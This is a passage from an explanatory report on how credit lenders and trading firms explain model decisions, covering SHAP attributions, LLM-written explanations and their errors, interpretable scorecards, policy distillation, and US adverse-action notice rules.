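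The 53% alone doesn't support that conclusion. Suppose a model subtracts one point of risk for every $10,000 of income, and the baseline income is $60,000. An applicant who earns $90,000 gets an attribution of −3 points, and one who earns $30,000 gets +3. If half the applicants earn more than the baseline, the more common sign applies to about 50% of applicants, even though higher income always lowers risk in this model. A better test of stability would be to recalculate each applicant's attribution with different baseline samples and see whether the sign changes.

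There are still reasons to distrust the direction reported for income. The ensemble receives income, loan amount and the ratio between them as three separate features. When SHAP changes income alone, the ratio no longer matches the other two, so SHAP runs the model on applicants who can't exist. The ensemble is also sensitive to small changes in its inputs. Altering them by about 1% moved the estimated probability of default by 7.8 percentage points on average. Applicants often report their own income, so a small reporting error could change the score and perhaps the reasons given for it.

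### The loan-grade problem

The interest rate and a previous default were among the features that raised risk most in the logistic regression, but in the ensemble they ranked 12th and 16th of 17 features. Pratama and Tseng think this is because the ensemble relies on the loan grade, a rating from A to G that already reflects the applicant's credit history, so the default record adds almost nothing.

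Suppose a lender lowers an applicant's grade from B to D because of a past default, and its scoring model uses the grade but not the default itself.

| Change to the application | Grade | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | D | 30% |
| Remove the default but keep the grade | D | 30% |
| Remove the default and recalculate the grade | B | 18% |

An attribution method applied only to the scoring model gives the past default a share of zero, as in the second row. This is correct, because the model does not use the default directly. But the third row shows that the default raised the applicant's risk by 12 points through the loan grade. A letter that cites only "loan grade" would describe the model accurately but still be misleading about the decision, because it would leave out the default that led to the refusal. That omission could also matter legally in the United States, where lenders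 must state their reasons for a refusal.

As with a "low credit score" from another company, Chen and colleagues' method could pass the grade's share of the attribution back to the default only with access to the model or rule that sets the grade. The public data contain only the letter grade.

Pratama and Tseng infer the role of the grade from the difference between the two models' rankings. Retraining the ensemble without the grade would test this more directly. If they are right, the past default should then become much more important. Their account is less convincing for the interest rate. They describe the grade as partly a function of the rate, but they also write that the grade determines the price of the loan. If the lender sets the rate after the grade, the rate can't help determine the grade.

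The LendingClub comparison may show the same effect. A higher interest rate raised the predicted chance of repayment in LightGBM but lowered it in all three language models. The LightGBM result looks odd because lenders usually charge riskier borrowers more. LightGBM's most important feature, the sub-grade, may already account for most of that risk, leaving the interest rate to capture only what remains. If so, an explanation that the high rate counted in the applicant's favour would be faithful to LightGBM but hard to believe.

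A trading stack could have a similar problem. If the policy in the carmaker trade used only the forecast, an attribution for the policy alone would assign no importance to the news, even if the news had produced the forecast. None of these credit studies tests whether this happens in real trading systems.

### An explanation that reversed three factors

Pratama and Tseng then audited one explanation in detail. The applicant is 34, rents a home, earns $92,000 a year and wants to borrow $92,000 for a business venture. The ensemble estimates a 94% probability of default. Phi-2's text attributes the high risk to the applicant's "age, income, and home ownership status" and adds that the loan's business purpose increases the risk further.

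| Factor | Direction in the attributions | Direction in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Loan amount | Raises risk (largest factor) | Not mentioned |
| Renting | Raises risk | Raises risk |
| Not owning a home | Raises risk | Not mentioned separately |
| Venture purpose | Lowers risk | Raises risk |
| Income | Lowers risk | Raises risk |
| Age | Lowers risk | Raises risk |

The explanation omits the loan amount, which had an attribution of +0.33, almost three times the next largest. An applicant who trusted this explanation might look for a better-paid job or give a different purpose for the loan, when the obvious thing to try is asking for a smaller loan. The three reversed factors had small attributions, between −0.01 and −0.07. Age had so little effect that mentioning it at all was a more serious mistake than reversing its direction.

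Pratama and Tseng conclude that Phi-2's general beliefs about credit, for instance that business ventures are risky, overrode the directions in the prompt. This is plausible, but the prompt's design may also have contributed. Age appeared only in the applicant's profile, not among the four factors given with a direction, so Phi-2 contradicted at most two of the supplied directions. The published template also includes requests for a comparison with "typical patterns" and a recommendation, both of which encourage the use of outside knowledge, and it has no instruction to keep to the supplied directions. Pratama and Tseng write that their prompt does everything the literature recommends, but a stricter one might have worked better.

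The audit covers a single case, which came with the system's code as a worked example, so it gives no error rate. Phi-2 is also small and dates from 2023. The case still shows that a fluent explanation can get the main reason for a decision wrong, even when the system has just calculated that reason. Because the system always picks Phi-2's most likely next word, it would produce the same wrong text every time it received this application.

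Some evidence suggests that newer models make similar mistakes. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) had five language models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, explain unfavourable decisions about 100 people in each of four data sets, one of which contained German loan applications from the 1970s. Each prompt included the three features with the largest SHAP values. The models sometimes made plausible but false statements, which tended to occur with particular feature values. Some social groups had these values more often, so they received less accurate explanations. The difference disappeared with a more faithful model, which suggests that a lender's choice of language model matters.

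Van den Bulck and colleagues also compared prompts that differed only in a protected attribute, such as sex or age. The scoring models had never used these attributes, but when the prompts disclosed them, the language models explained less to some groups that have historically faced discrimination, or described their cases more negatively. Leaving the attributes out removed most of these differences, but not the differences in accuracy. Two applicants with the same score and the same attributions could therefore receive different explanations.

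### Copying reasons and guessing them

Phi-2 was given the main factors. In *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*, Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead tested language models that had to work them out themselves. They trained a logistic regression and an XGBoost model on LendingClub loans with 24 features, and gave two tasks to GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

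In the first task, the language models were given a list of features in order of importance and had to copy it. They made one error in 3,000 outputs, when Claude wrote "Past 2 Months" instead of "Past 2 Years" in a feature about late payments. In the second task, the models were given only the applicant's data and the predicted probability of default, and had to name the four most important features. The table shows the average share of those four features that they named correctly.

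| Scoring model and prompt | GPT-4-turbo | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, no examples | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Logistic regression, two examples | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| XGBoost, no examples | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| XGBoost, two examples | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.20 |

Choosing four features at random would give an average of 0.17, so three of the six results without examples are worse than guessing. However, the scoring is strict. The data include both a loan grade and a sub-grade, and both a highest and a lowest credit score. If a language model names the grade when the reference list has the sub-grade, that answer is marked wrong.

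The two examples helped, especially with logistic regression, but some of the improvement may have come from copying. Each example showed another applicant's data with the correct four features. Geng and colleagues publish a sample ranking whose top four features are the same as those in one of the logistic regression examples, so repeating that example's answer would have earned a perfect score for that applicant.

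Geng and colleagues conclude that language models can present attributions but shouldn't replace the methods that calculate them. Their results support the claim about replacement well for the models they tested. The claim about presentation goes further than the copying task showed, because that task involved no prose or directions, which is where Phi-2 made its worst errors. Geng and colleagues suggest a harder test for future work, in which the model receives a shuffled ranking along with the applicant's data. A model that only translates the ranking should repeat the shuffled order, while one that relies on what it learned about credit in training would tend to correct it.

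### Checking the text before anyone reads it

Pratama and Tseng propose three checks on every generated explanation:

- Membership: every feature that the text names must be among the factors in the prompt.
- Direction: if the text states that a factor raised or lowered the risk, the attribution must have the same sign.
- Coverage: the text must name the largest factor.

Phi-2's text fails all three, because it cites age, reverses the venture purpose and omits the loan amount. The system would discard a failing text and fill in a fixed template instead. For this applicant, the template might produce "The amount you asked to borrow raised the estimated risk the most. Renting your home also raised it." The wording is dull, but a program can guarantee that it matches the attributions.

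Pratama and Tseng describe the checks as requiring no model calls. Comparing signs is simple, but a program first has to identify the claims in the text. "Home ownership status", for instance, could refer to either of two features in their data. Wang's poker study showed that searching for key phrases is risky.

*An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) uses a language model to extract each feature's rank, direction and value from the text, and a fixed rule to compare these with the SHAP results. The system then sends any errors back to the writing model for correction. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the number of texts with errors fell by 90% after three rounds. This is strong evidence that feedback helps, but the same kind of check guided the revisions and measured the improvement, so mistakes that the extraction step misses would remain in the text without affecting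 the 90% figure.

*A Two-Stage LLM Framework for Accessible and Verified XAI Explanations* (2026) uses a second language model to decide whether to accept an explanation or return it for revision. This model can catch problems that simple rules can't, such as an illogical argument. But it might share assumptions about credit with the model that wrote the explanation, and accept a statement that is plausible but false. A fixed comparison is safer for checking directions and values because the right answer is already stored.

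A text can pass all three of Pratama and Tseng's checks and still mislead. For example, it might correctly state that the loan amount raised the risk, then add that people who borrow this much usually manage money badly. The factor, its direction and its importance would all be correct, but the reason given would be invented. A letter that cites the loan grade but omits the past default would also pass, because the attributions omit the default too.

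The checks also assume that the attributions are faithful, as He and Martens acknowledge for their own approach. To test this assumption in the audited case, the lender could rerun the ensemble with a loan of $46,000 and a correspondingly updated loan-to-income ratio. If the estimated risk fell sharply, the loan amount would be a reason worth giving to the applicant. If the risk barely changed, the loan amount would be the wrong reason to give, even in a text that passed every check.

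## Using a model that can be read directly

A lender can avoid depending on attributions by scoring applicants with an inherently interpretable model. The best-known test of this idea in lending comes from a 2018 competition.

### The FICO challenge

FICO, a US credit-scoring company, gave researchers data on about 10,000 applications for home equity credit lines and challenged them to produce an explainable model of default risk. A team based mainly at Duke University submitted an interpretable model rather than a black box (a model too complicated or too secret for anyone to follow) with explanations added afterwards. Chen, Lin and colleagues explained in *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018) that each of the 23 features already had a clear meaning, and that most methods perform about equally well on data of this kind. They were less sure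 that FICO wanted such a model, since a company that sells scores may prefer to keep the calculation secret. FICO still gave the entry its Recognition Award.

The model calculates a score in three steps.

1. It sorts each feature into ranges and gives each range a number of points.
2. It adds up the points for related features, plus a constant, to form ten "subscales", such as late payments or length of credit history. The logistic function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns each sum into a probability of default.
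3. It multiplies each of these probabilities by a fixed weight, adds the results and applies the logistic function again.

The final probability is

$$r = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_{k=1}^{10} \alpha_k r_k\Big)$$

where $r_k$ is the probability from subscale $k$, $\alpha_k$ is its weight and $b$ is a constant. One subscale uses only the external risk estimate, a ready-made score on which higher numbers mean lower risk.

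| External risk estimate | Points |
|---|---|
| Below 64 | +1.799 |
| 64 to 70 | +1.017 |
| 71 to 75 | +0.269 |
| 76 to 80 | −0.326 |
| 81 or more | −1.094 |

An applicant can see from this table that raising the estimate from 63 to 64 removes 0.782 points, while raising it from 64 to 70 changes nothing. The team also constrained the training so that improving such a feature can never increase the estimated risk.

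In *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021) compared the model with others on the same data. They tested most of the other models once with the original features and once with features sorted into ranges.

| Model | Accuracy, original features | Accuracy, features in ranges | ROC-AUC, features in ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretable model | – | 73.8% | 0.806 |
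| Logistic regression | 69.9% | 73.1% | 0.801 |
| XGBoost | 70.9% | 73.2% | 0.800 |
| Neural network, two layers | 68.4% | 73.1% | 0.800 |
| Random forest | 67.9% | 69.7% | 0.757 |

About half of the applicants defaulted, so guessing would be right about half the time. The interpretable model's lead over XGBoost is small compared with the variation between test samples, which was about 2 percentage points, but there is no sign that it lost accuracy. Sorting the features into ranges mattered more than the choice between XGBoost, a neural network and logistic regression. This is good evidence for one data set, whose applicants FICO had already selected as at risk of default.

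Even with a fully readable model, someone has to choose which reasons to put in a short summary. For an applicant with an estimated risk of 95.2%, the team took the two subscales with the largest weighted scores and listed two factors from each. Two of the four factors were an average time on file of 48 months or less and an average time on file of 69 months or less. The first implies the second, so the list covers only three features.

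The ranking also measures each subscale against zero rather than against a typical applicant. If one subscale contributes 1.9 points for this applicant and 1.8 for a typical one, and a second contributes 1.2 points for this applicant and 0.3 for a typical one, the ranking would put the first subscale on top, although the second differs more from the typical applicant's. The choice of baseline therefore still affects the summary, but the applicant can check the summary against the full calculation.

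### Rudin's argument

Rudin (2018), a member of the Duke team, made the general case for such models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a separate model meant to replicate most of a black box's behaviour. An explanation that always matched what the black box computes would be the same model, and nobody would need the black box. Any other explanation must sometimes be wrong. If it agrees with the black box 90% of the time, it is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and the person relying on it doesn't know which ones.

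Two models can reach the same answers from different features, so matching outputs are not enough either. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica built a linear model that approximated the score and depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race too. Rudin argues that COMPAS may use only features correlated with race, such as age and criminal history. She suggests calling such approximations "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

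Rudin also calls it a myth that interpretable models are necessarily less accurate. She writes that simple and complex models often perform about equally well on structured data with meaningful features, once the data has been carefully prepared. When she helped predict failures in New York City's power grid, the methods' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed data set. Interpreting the results led to bigger gains because it helped the team find errors in the data and false assumptions about it.

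She acknowledges that interpretable models take more computation and expertise to build, and that companies profit from secrecy. Her stronger policy proposal would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task, so they would at least have to try one.

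The argument about agreement is convincing for a substitute model meant to describe every decision, but it is weaker against narrower claims. For example, "Without the good news, the fund would have bought nothing" can be completely true of one order without reproducing the policy, and a rerun can confirm it. Rudin objects to such counterfactuals because the smallest change may differ from person to person, and because a black box makes it hard to account for information outside the database. A verified counterfactual may be enough for an applicant who wants to know what to change, but a lender that has to approve the model for thousands of future applicants needs to know much more.

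### Replies to the argument

Some critics think Rudin overstates how rarely interpretable models are less accurate than black boxes. Skeptric's blog post *Interpretable models with Cynthia Rudin* (2020) calls an article she co-wrote "hyperbolic" for claiming that interpretable models always work as well, but it offers no data of its own. In slides published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, Rudin makes a more limited claim, that "most" methods are equally accurate on tabular data.

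Pratama and Tseng's loan data provide better evidence of a gap, since logistic regression did much worse than the ensemble on them. But plain logistic regression may not be the best interpretable model for those data. On the FICO data, sorting the features into ranges raised logistic regression's ROC-AUC from 0.771 to 0.801. A model like the Duke team's might have closed part of the gap on Pratama and Tseng's data too, but it would have to be tested on them to find out how much.

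Rudin's argument is harder to apply to text. A morning's headlines don't come as 23 meaningful features, and a scorecard can't use them until something turns them into numbers. A fund could ask its language model narrow questions, such as whether the carmaker raised its delivery targets, and give the answers to a scorecard. An analyst could check each answer against the headlines, which is much harder to do with a general news score of +0.6. However, the fund would lose any information its questions didn't cover, and it still wouldn't know how the language model arrived at its answers.

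In a stacked system, an opaque input also limits what a readable final model can explain, because the model makes only the last step clear. In the FICO entry, for example, Chen, Lin and colleagues describe the external risk estimate as a consolidated version of other risk markers. Their table shows exactly how many points an estimate of 33 receives, but not why the applicant's estimate is 33. The "low credit score" from another company and the loan grade have the same problem.

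### Filters and rules for trading

Some researchers in trading have tried to add a control layer to an opaque forecaster instead of replacing it. *Towards Explainable and Reliable AI in Finance* (Isufaj, Mollá and Prendinger, 2025) uses one network, Chronos, to predict whether a fund that tracks the S&P 500 will rise or fall. A second network estimates whether each prediction is reliable, and the system acts only on those rated reliable.

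They report precision, the share of predictions that were right, and recall, the share of actual moves the system predicted. The last column converts these percentages into counts.

| Predicted move | Precision | Recall | For every 100 such moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise, no filter | 55% | 52% | 52 caught, about 43 false alarms |
| Rise, with filter | 70% | 7% | 7 caught, 3 false alarms |
| Fall, no filter | 32% | 46% | 46 caught, about 98 false alarms |
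| Fall, with filter | 83% | 4% | 4 caught, about 1 false alarm |

The filter removes most of the false alarms along with most of the correct predictions. With so few predictions left, the precision figures may be unstable. Isufaj and colleagues don't report the number of test cases or the trading profits, so it is unclear whether the filter would make money. The filter also doesn't explain anything, because the second network is as opaque as the first and labels predictions "unreliable" without giving a reason.

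Isufaj and colleagues propose a layer of written rules to provide reasons, which they sketch but do not test. One rule recognises a price pattern that traders call a bottoming tail. Among other conditions, the day's low must be the lowest in 90 days, trading volume must be in the top 10% for that period, and the closing price must be in the top quarter of the day's range. A program can report which condition failed, or give a message such as "the trade was vetoed because volatility exceeded the safe threshold".

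That message fully explains why a trade did not happen, because the rule alone was enough to stop it. The rules explain much less when a trade does happen. They show that the order was allowed, but not where the forecast behind it came from. Likewise, the cap on the carmaker holding explains the size of the purchase, but not why the policy produced a buy order.

### Turning a policy into a tree

Another approach, called distillation, is to train a simple model to imitate a policy. The usual steps are to record the policy's action in many situations, fit a decision tree to these records, and measure how often the tree and the policy choose the same action in situations not used for fitting.

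The fund can then use the tree in two ways. If the tree places the orders, it is the new policy, and its rules are the true explanation of every order. Its past disagreements with the old policy matter only if they affect profit or risk. If the old policy still places the orders, the tree is a post-hoc explanation and is wrong about every order on which the two disagree. Rudin's objection applies only to this second use.

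A tree of this kind may also be too large to read. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026), trees with up to 15 questions in a row had about 1,800 decision points each. A person could still follow the 15 or fewer conditions behind one decision, but could hardly take in the whole tree. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) removes branches step by step and measures the reward after each cut. Neither paper is about finance, but a fund could use the same pruning method to find the smallest tree with acceptable results.

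Few figures exist for how often a tree agrees with a trading policy. The closest are probably Portelli's, which range from 49% to 58% for small trees that imitated the agents' overall daily direction. Portelli did not use these trees to trade, so their returns are unknown.

A tree's rate of agreement with the policy can also be a poor guide to its profit. Suppose a policy earns $50,000 in a year of 250 trading days, $40,000 of it on five days. A tree that copies the policy except on those five days, when it stays out of the market, agrees 98% of the time but earns only $10,000. A tree that disagrees on 100 days when prices barely move may earn nearly the full $50,000.

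Mistakes can also build up once the tree makes the trades. If it fails to buy 400 carmaker shares on Monday, it starts Tuesday with 600 shares instead of 1,000, a situation that may never have appeared in the original policy's records. To prepare for this, *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) uses a method that also collects situations the tree reaches and labels each with the original policy's action. A fund that keeps its original policy can do the same in a simulator.

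### Distilled trading policies

Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025), in *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, address the problem of a few important days directly. They distil a policy into a linear formula, which is simpler than a tree, by maximising

$$\mathbb{E}\big[A(s,a)\big] - \eta \sum_{s,a} \big(\pi_I(a \mid s) - \pi_E(a \mid s)\big)^2$$

Here $\pi_E$ is the original policy, $\pi_I$ is the readable one, and $A$ is the advantage, which measures how much better an action is than the original policy's average choice. The squared term rewards imitation everywhere. The advantage term adds weight to the moments when the choice of action matters most, and $\eta$ sets the balance between the two terms.

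Dispoto and colleagues' trading policy used sets of decision trees to buy or sell one unit of an asset, based on prices, volumes and the time. Distillation reduced it to almost a single rule: buy if traders at the best available prices want to buy more than others want to sell, and sell short if the reverse is true. They consider the rule's profits satisfactory compared with the original policy's, but they show the profits only in a chart and don't report how often the two agree. They note that the rule is profitable without trading costs, as in their test. A rule that changes position whenever the balance of orders shifts could easily lose money once each trade has a cost.

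It is doubtful whether the rule also describes the original policy. Dispoto and colleagues report that most of the original policy's features had high importance, while the rule uses only two. The method also favours profitable actions, so it could find a good rule that the original policy did not follow. This doesn't matter if a fund trades with the rule. But a fund that keeps the original policy should count how often the policy traded against the rule before presenting the rule as an explanation.

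The best evidence that a readable replacement can keep a trading policy's performance comes from option hedging. In *What Does Deep Hedging Actually Learn?*, Zernikov (2026) trained agents to protect the holder of a call option on the S&P 500 by selling the index short. The agents usually sold less than the amount given by the standard Black-Scholes formula, because expected volatility tends to rise when the index falls, which limits the fall in the option's price.

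For example, the formula might predict that an option gains or loses $5 when the index moves by $10, so the holder sells half a unit of the index. If changes in volatility reduce the option's actual move to $4, the holder loses $1 when the index rises by $10, because the option gains $4 and the short position loses $5. Selling 0.4 units instead removes the loss.

Zernikov then searched for short formulas that imitated the agents and traded with them on later data. The formulas kept much of the agents' advantage over Black-Scholes and sometimes increased it. They also kept the agents' weaknesses, including losses on bad days in 2022. In 2023, selling less than Black-Scholes prescribed could make results more variable, because the usual link with volatility was unusually weak. A readable rule gives a risk manager a specific assumption to monitor, though readability did not make the rule safer.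 The tests ignored trading costs. The agents also received only four inputs, and policies with hundreds of inputs may be harder to imitate with short formulas.

A fund can also train a tree as the policy from the start, instead of training it to imitate another policy. Vyetrenko and Xu (2019) did this in *Risk-Sensitive Compact Decision Trees for Autonomous Execution* to carry out large orders at low cost in a simulated market. The tree doesn't copy an earlier policy, so there is no agreement rate to measure, and the fund only has to check whether the tree trades well enough.

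None of these policies received a language model's output, so their results apply to full trading stacks only by analogy. In the carmaker stack, a decision tree replacing the policy might buy 1,000 shares when the forecast is above 0.5% and the news score is above −0.1. The fund could then see from the tree, without a swap test, that changing the news score from 0.6 to 0 would not change the order if the forecast stayed at 0.8%. It would still need other methods to find out why the headlines scored 0.6 and how that score affected the forecast.

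## What lenders must tell applicants in the United States and the European Union

A lender that uses an opaque model must still tell applicants why it refused them. US law has required this since the 1970s, and European law has more recently added several rights to an explanation. These rules cover credit, not trading, but they are the clearest case in finance where giving a convincing but false reason can break the law.

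### The duty to give specific reasons

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in US lending, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB's) Regulation B sets out how lenders must comply. Under CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender has 30 days after receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If the lender refuses, it must send an adverse action notice that either gives the reasons or explains how to request them within 60 days. The reasons must be specific and must be the principal ones. Telling applicants only that they missed a minimum score or didn't meet the lender's internal standards is not enough. Businesses with revenue above $1 million get written reasons only if they ask.

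The official commentary on this rule, CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, comes close to requiring faithfulness. The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal reason. The lender must give the true reason even if a false one would be more plausible, as when an applicant can't see what the age of a car has to do with repaying a loan.

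A lawful notice can still give the applicant very little information. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted, so it can write "length of residence" without adding "too short". The commentary also advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. In the case that Pratama and Tseng audited, Phi-2's text would have failed as a notice because it omitted the main reason. But a notice that only names factors can't get a factor's direction wrong, because it doesn't give one.

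Regulation B's sample forms include a checklist of 23 common reasons and a space for others. According to CustomsMobile's *Appendix C to Part 1002*, an unofficial copy of the forms and their instructions, a lender can't tick the closest item if its real reason isn't listed. For example, a lender that considers only references from banks should write "insufficient bank references" instead of "insufficient credit references".

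### Decisions made in stages

When a lender uses a scoring model and then a loan officer, the commentary requires the reasons for a refusal to come from the stage the applicant failed. If the applicant passes the scoring stage but the officer refuses the loan, the reasons must be factors the officer reviewed, even if the model also scored them. If the score falls in a grey area and the officer then refuses the loan, the reasons must come from both stages. If a single fact, such as a bankruptcy, triggers an automatic refusal, the lender must disclose that fact.

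This rule suits systems in which each stage passes or fails the applicant. In a stacked system, the first model may only supply a number to the second, as when a bank buys another company's credit score. The applicant then hasn't failed any one stage.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act, a separate law, requires a lender that used a credit score in a refusal to disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if the number of recent inquiries is one of them. Under the CFPB commentary, this list does not replace the reasons for the refusal itself. A bank that refused someone because of late payments in a credit report must cite the late payments, not just its use of the report.

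That example supports tracing a reason back to the underlying record. It doesn't settle what a bank should write when a purchased score is one of many inputs and the bank can't determine which records produced the score. A lender's own loan grade raises a similar question, because a past default may affect the decision only through the grade.

### From scores to reason codes

Lenders usually choose the reasons for a notice from a fixed list of short phrases called reason codes. To do this, they need to rank the factors against a baseline. Under the commentary, the lender can compare the applicant's score on each factor with either the average among applicants who only just passed or the average among all applicants.

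Suppose a scorecard approves everyone with at least 200 points, and an invented applicant gets 140.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Gap | Average of all applicants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 20 | 45 | 25 | 40 | 20 |
| Card balances | 15 | 25 | 10 | 45 | 30 |
| Length of credit history | 20 | 38 | 18 | 30 | 10 |
| Debt relative to income | 30 | 36 | 6 | 45 | 15 |
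| Recent inquiries | 25 | 33 | 8 | 28 | 3 |
| Time in current job | 30 | 25 | −5 | 37 | 7 |
| Total | 140 | 202 | 62 | 225 | 85 |

When the applicant is compared with those who narrowly passed, the four largest gaps are in missed payments, credit history, card balances and recent inquiries. When the comparison is with all applicants, card balances show the largest gap, and debt relative to income replaces recent inquiries in the top four. The two notices would therefore differ in their main reason and in one of their four items, even though the applicant, scorecard and decision are the same.

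Both lists are accurate, but one compares the applicant with people who barely got the loan, and the other with a typical applicant. Neither shows which factor would be easiest to improve, although someone who hopes to pass next time would probably find the first more useful. The commentary also allows any method with substantially similar results. The Duke team's summary for the FICO challenge would not obviously qualify, because it measured each subscale against zero instead of an average.

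For a scorecard, these gaps are the same as Shapley values with the sign reversed, because the model just adds up points. A lender with a more complex model can follow much the same procedure:

1. Choose a comparison group, for instance 100 applicants whose estimated risk was just low enough for approval.
2. Use SHAP to compare the refused applicant with each of them, and average the attributions.
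3. Add up the attributions of inputs that describe the same thing.
4. Discard factors that lowered the estimated risk, and rank the others.
5. Translate the highest-ranked factors, usually no more than four, into reason codes.
6. Rerun the model with those factors set to the values of the comparison group, and check that the refusal becomes an approval.

Step 3 can change the main reason. Suppose payments that were 30, 60 and 90 days late raised the risk by 2, 2 and 3 points, and card balances raised it by 5. Card balances rank first when each factor is counted separately, but late payments rank first when they are added together, with 7 points. Geng and colleagues add up attributions this way for home ownership, which their models receive as four separate columns.

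In step 5, someone has to choose a phrase for each input. A careless choice can turn a correct attribution into a wrong reason, for example if "months since the last missed payment" becomes "limited credit experience".

Regulation B doesn't require step 6, but the step would catch some bad lists. In the scorecard example, raising the four listed factors to the averages of applicants who just passed adds 61 points, bringing the total to 201. Doing the same with the other list and the averages of all applicants adds 75 points, bringing the total to 215. Each list is therefore enough to explain the refusal. If a total had stayed below 200, the list would have been missing an important reason.

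The commentary's two accepted methods suit scorecards better than complex models. Both assume that each factor has its own score, which isn't true when two factors raise the risk only in combination, as in the refusal Shanklin and colleagues describe. The commentary has no test for when SHAP results for such a model are "substantially similar" to those of the accepted methods.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

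In Circular 2022-03, the CFPB confirmed that lenders must give specific reasons even when a complex algorithm makes those reasons hard to identify. Circular 2023-03 addressed whether lenders using complex models can rely on the checklist of sample reasons. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB calls for increased specificity and accuracy on reasons for credit denials* (2023) summarised the CFPB's answer as "in many circumstances, no". When it announced the circular, the CFPB (2023) objected to lenders completing notices as a box-ticking exercise. For instance, if a lender lowered someone's credit limit because of how they spent money, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague a reason.

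The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) reports that they were among 67 documents the agency withdrew that day, and advises consumer lawyers on how to keep using the withdrawn documents in court.

The withdrawal had a limited effect because most of what the circulars contained is also in Regulation B. The ban on ticking the closest reason is in the instructions to the sample forms, and the duty to describe the factors actually scored has no exception for complicated models. However, a footnote to the 2022 circular has no clear counterpart in the regulation. In it, the CFPB warned that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders using them must be able to validate their accuracy. A lender that gives inaccurate reasons still breaks the rule, but the CFPB no longer has this guidance telling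 lenders to test the method that produced them.

In April 2026 the CFPB also amended Regulation B. The changes, summarised in CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, removed the "effects test", under which a policy that harmed a protected group could be unlawful even without intent to discriminate. They also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. The duty to give reasons remains, and the July 2026 examination manual, CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)* (2026), still includes it.

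The amendments took effect on 21 July 2026. A lawsuit in Washington challenges them, but the plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the amendments while the case proceeds (Mondaq, *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB’s Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward*, 2026). Written arguments in that case will continue until January 2027. The National Consumer Law Center, which represents two other organisations, announced that they had filed a second suit in Massachusetts on 29 October (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026).

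### Testing commercial explanation tools

To meet the duty with a complex model, a lender needs an explanation tool that finds the real reasons. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023), the main independent test of such tools, is now several years old. It evaluated tools from seven companies and some open-source ones. Stanford researchers and FinRegLab, a nonprofit research organisation, ran the study jointly, with funding from JPMorgan Chase and others.

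All the tools had to explain the same models, which estimated default risk from US consumers' credit records from 2009 to 2017. The models ranged from a logistic regression to a neural network with hundreds of features. Four of the companies also contributed their own models.

For refusals, the researchers used two tests of what they call fidelity.

- They took the features that a tool had identified for a refused applicant and looked at other applicants with similar values. If the tool was right, the model should have refused most of them too.
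- They changed the identified features in the applicant's favour and measured how far the estimated risk fell. They compared this with the effect of changing random features, and of changing features closely correlated with the identified ones.

The comparison with correlated features is demanding and useful because a tool could easily beat a random choice while identifying the wrong card balance, since someone with a high balance on one card often has high balances on others. The test of similar applicants is weaker on its own because people who share one problem often share others, and the model may have rejected them for those other problems.

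Some tools passed both tests, including for complex models. Others did no better than correlated features, or even random ones. The gap between the best and worst tools was wider for complex models, but the poor tools also performed badly on simple ones. No tool was best at every task, and Blattner and colleagues stress that both the choice of method, such as SHAP or LIME, and how a lender sets it up matter.

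The tools with good fidelity mostly agreed, while those with poor fidelity were more likely to give inconsistent results. Even good tools disagreed more about complex models, often because such models split one factor into many features. For example, one tool might identify mortgage payments that were 30 days late as the reason, and another might identify payments that were 90 days late. Most of these disagreements disappeared when the researchers combined related features or accounted for correlations. This is reassuring for notices, because both tools would lead to the same reason code.

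Part of that improvement is automatic, however. Suppose a model has 40 features in eight groups. Two random lists of four features share an average of 0.4 features, while two random lists of four groups share an average of two groups. Agreement on groups should therefore have to meet a higher standard than agreement on features.

The evaluation could not cover every step from model to notice. The company that supplied the data had masked the feature names, so the researchers could not test the translation into reason codes. The models were also less refined than those lenders use. Because there was no agreed list of correct reasons, the researchers could rank the tools but couldn't measure how often an applicant would have received the right reasons.

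They also found that a good explanation does not always lead to a good remedy. Some tools could identify features behind much of the difference in outcomes between groups such as races, but dropping a few of those features barely improved fairness and made the models noticeably less accurate. Automated searches that considered fairness during training found better alternatives.

No comparable independent test of commercial tools seems to have followed. In *Model explainability reexplained* (2025), Zest AI reports an experiment that it believes confirms the accuracy of its explanations, and distinguishes its methods from "problematic" post-hoc ones. But Zest AI sells the product it tested. Newer academic work, such as Pratama and Tseng's comparison of SHAP and LIME, gives less reason for confidence.

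### The Dun & Bradstreet judgment

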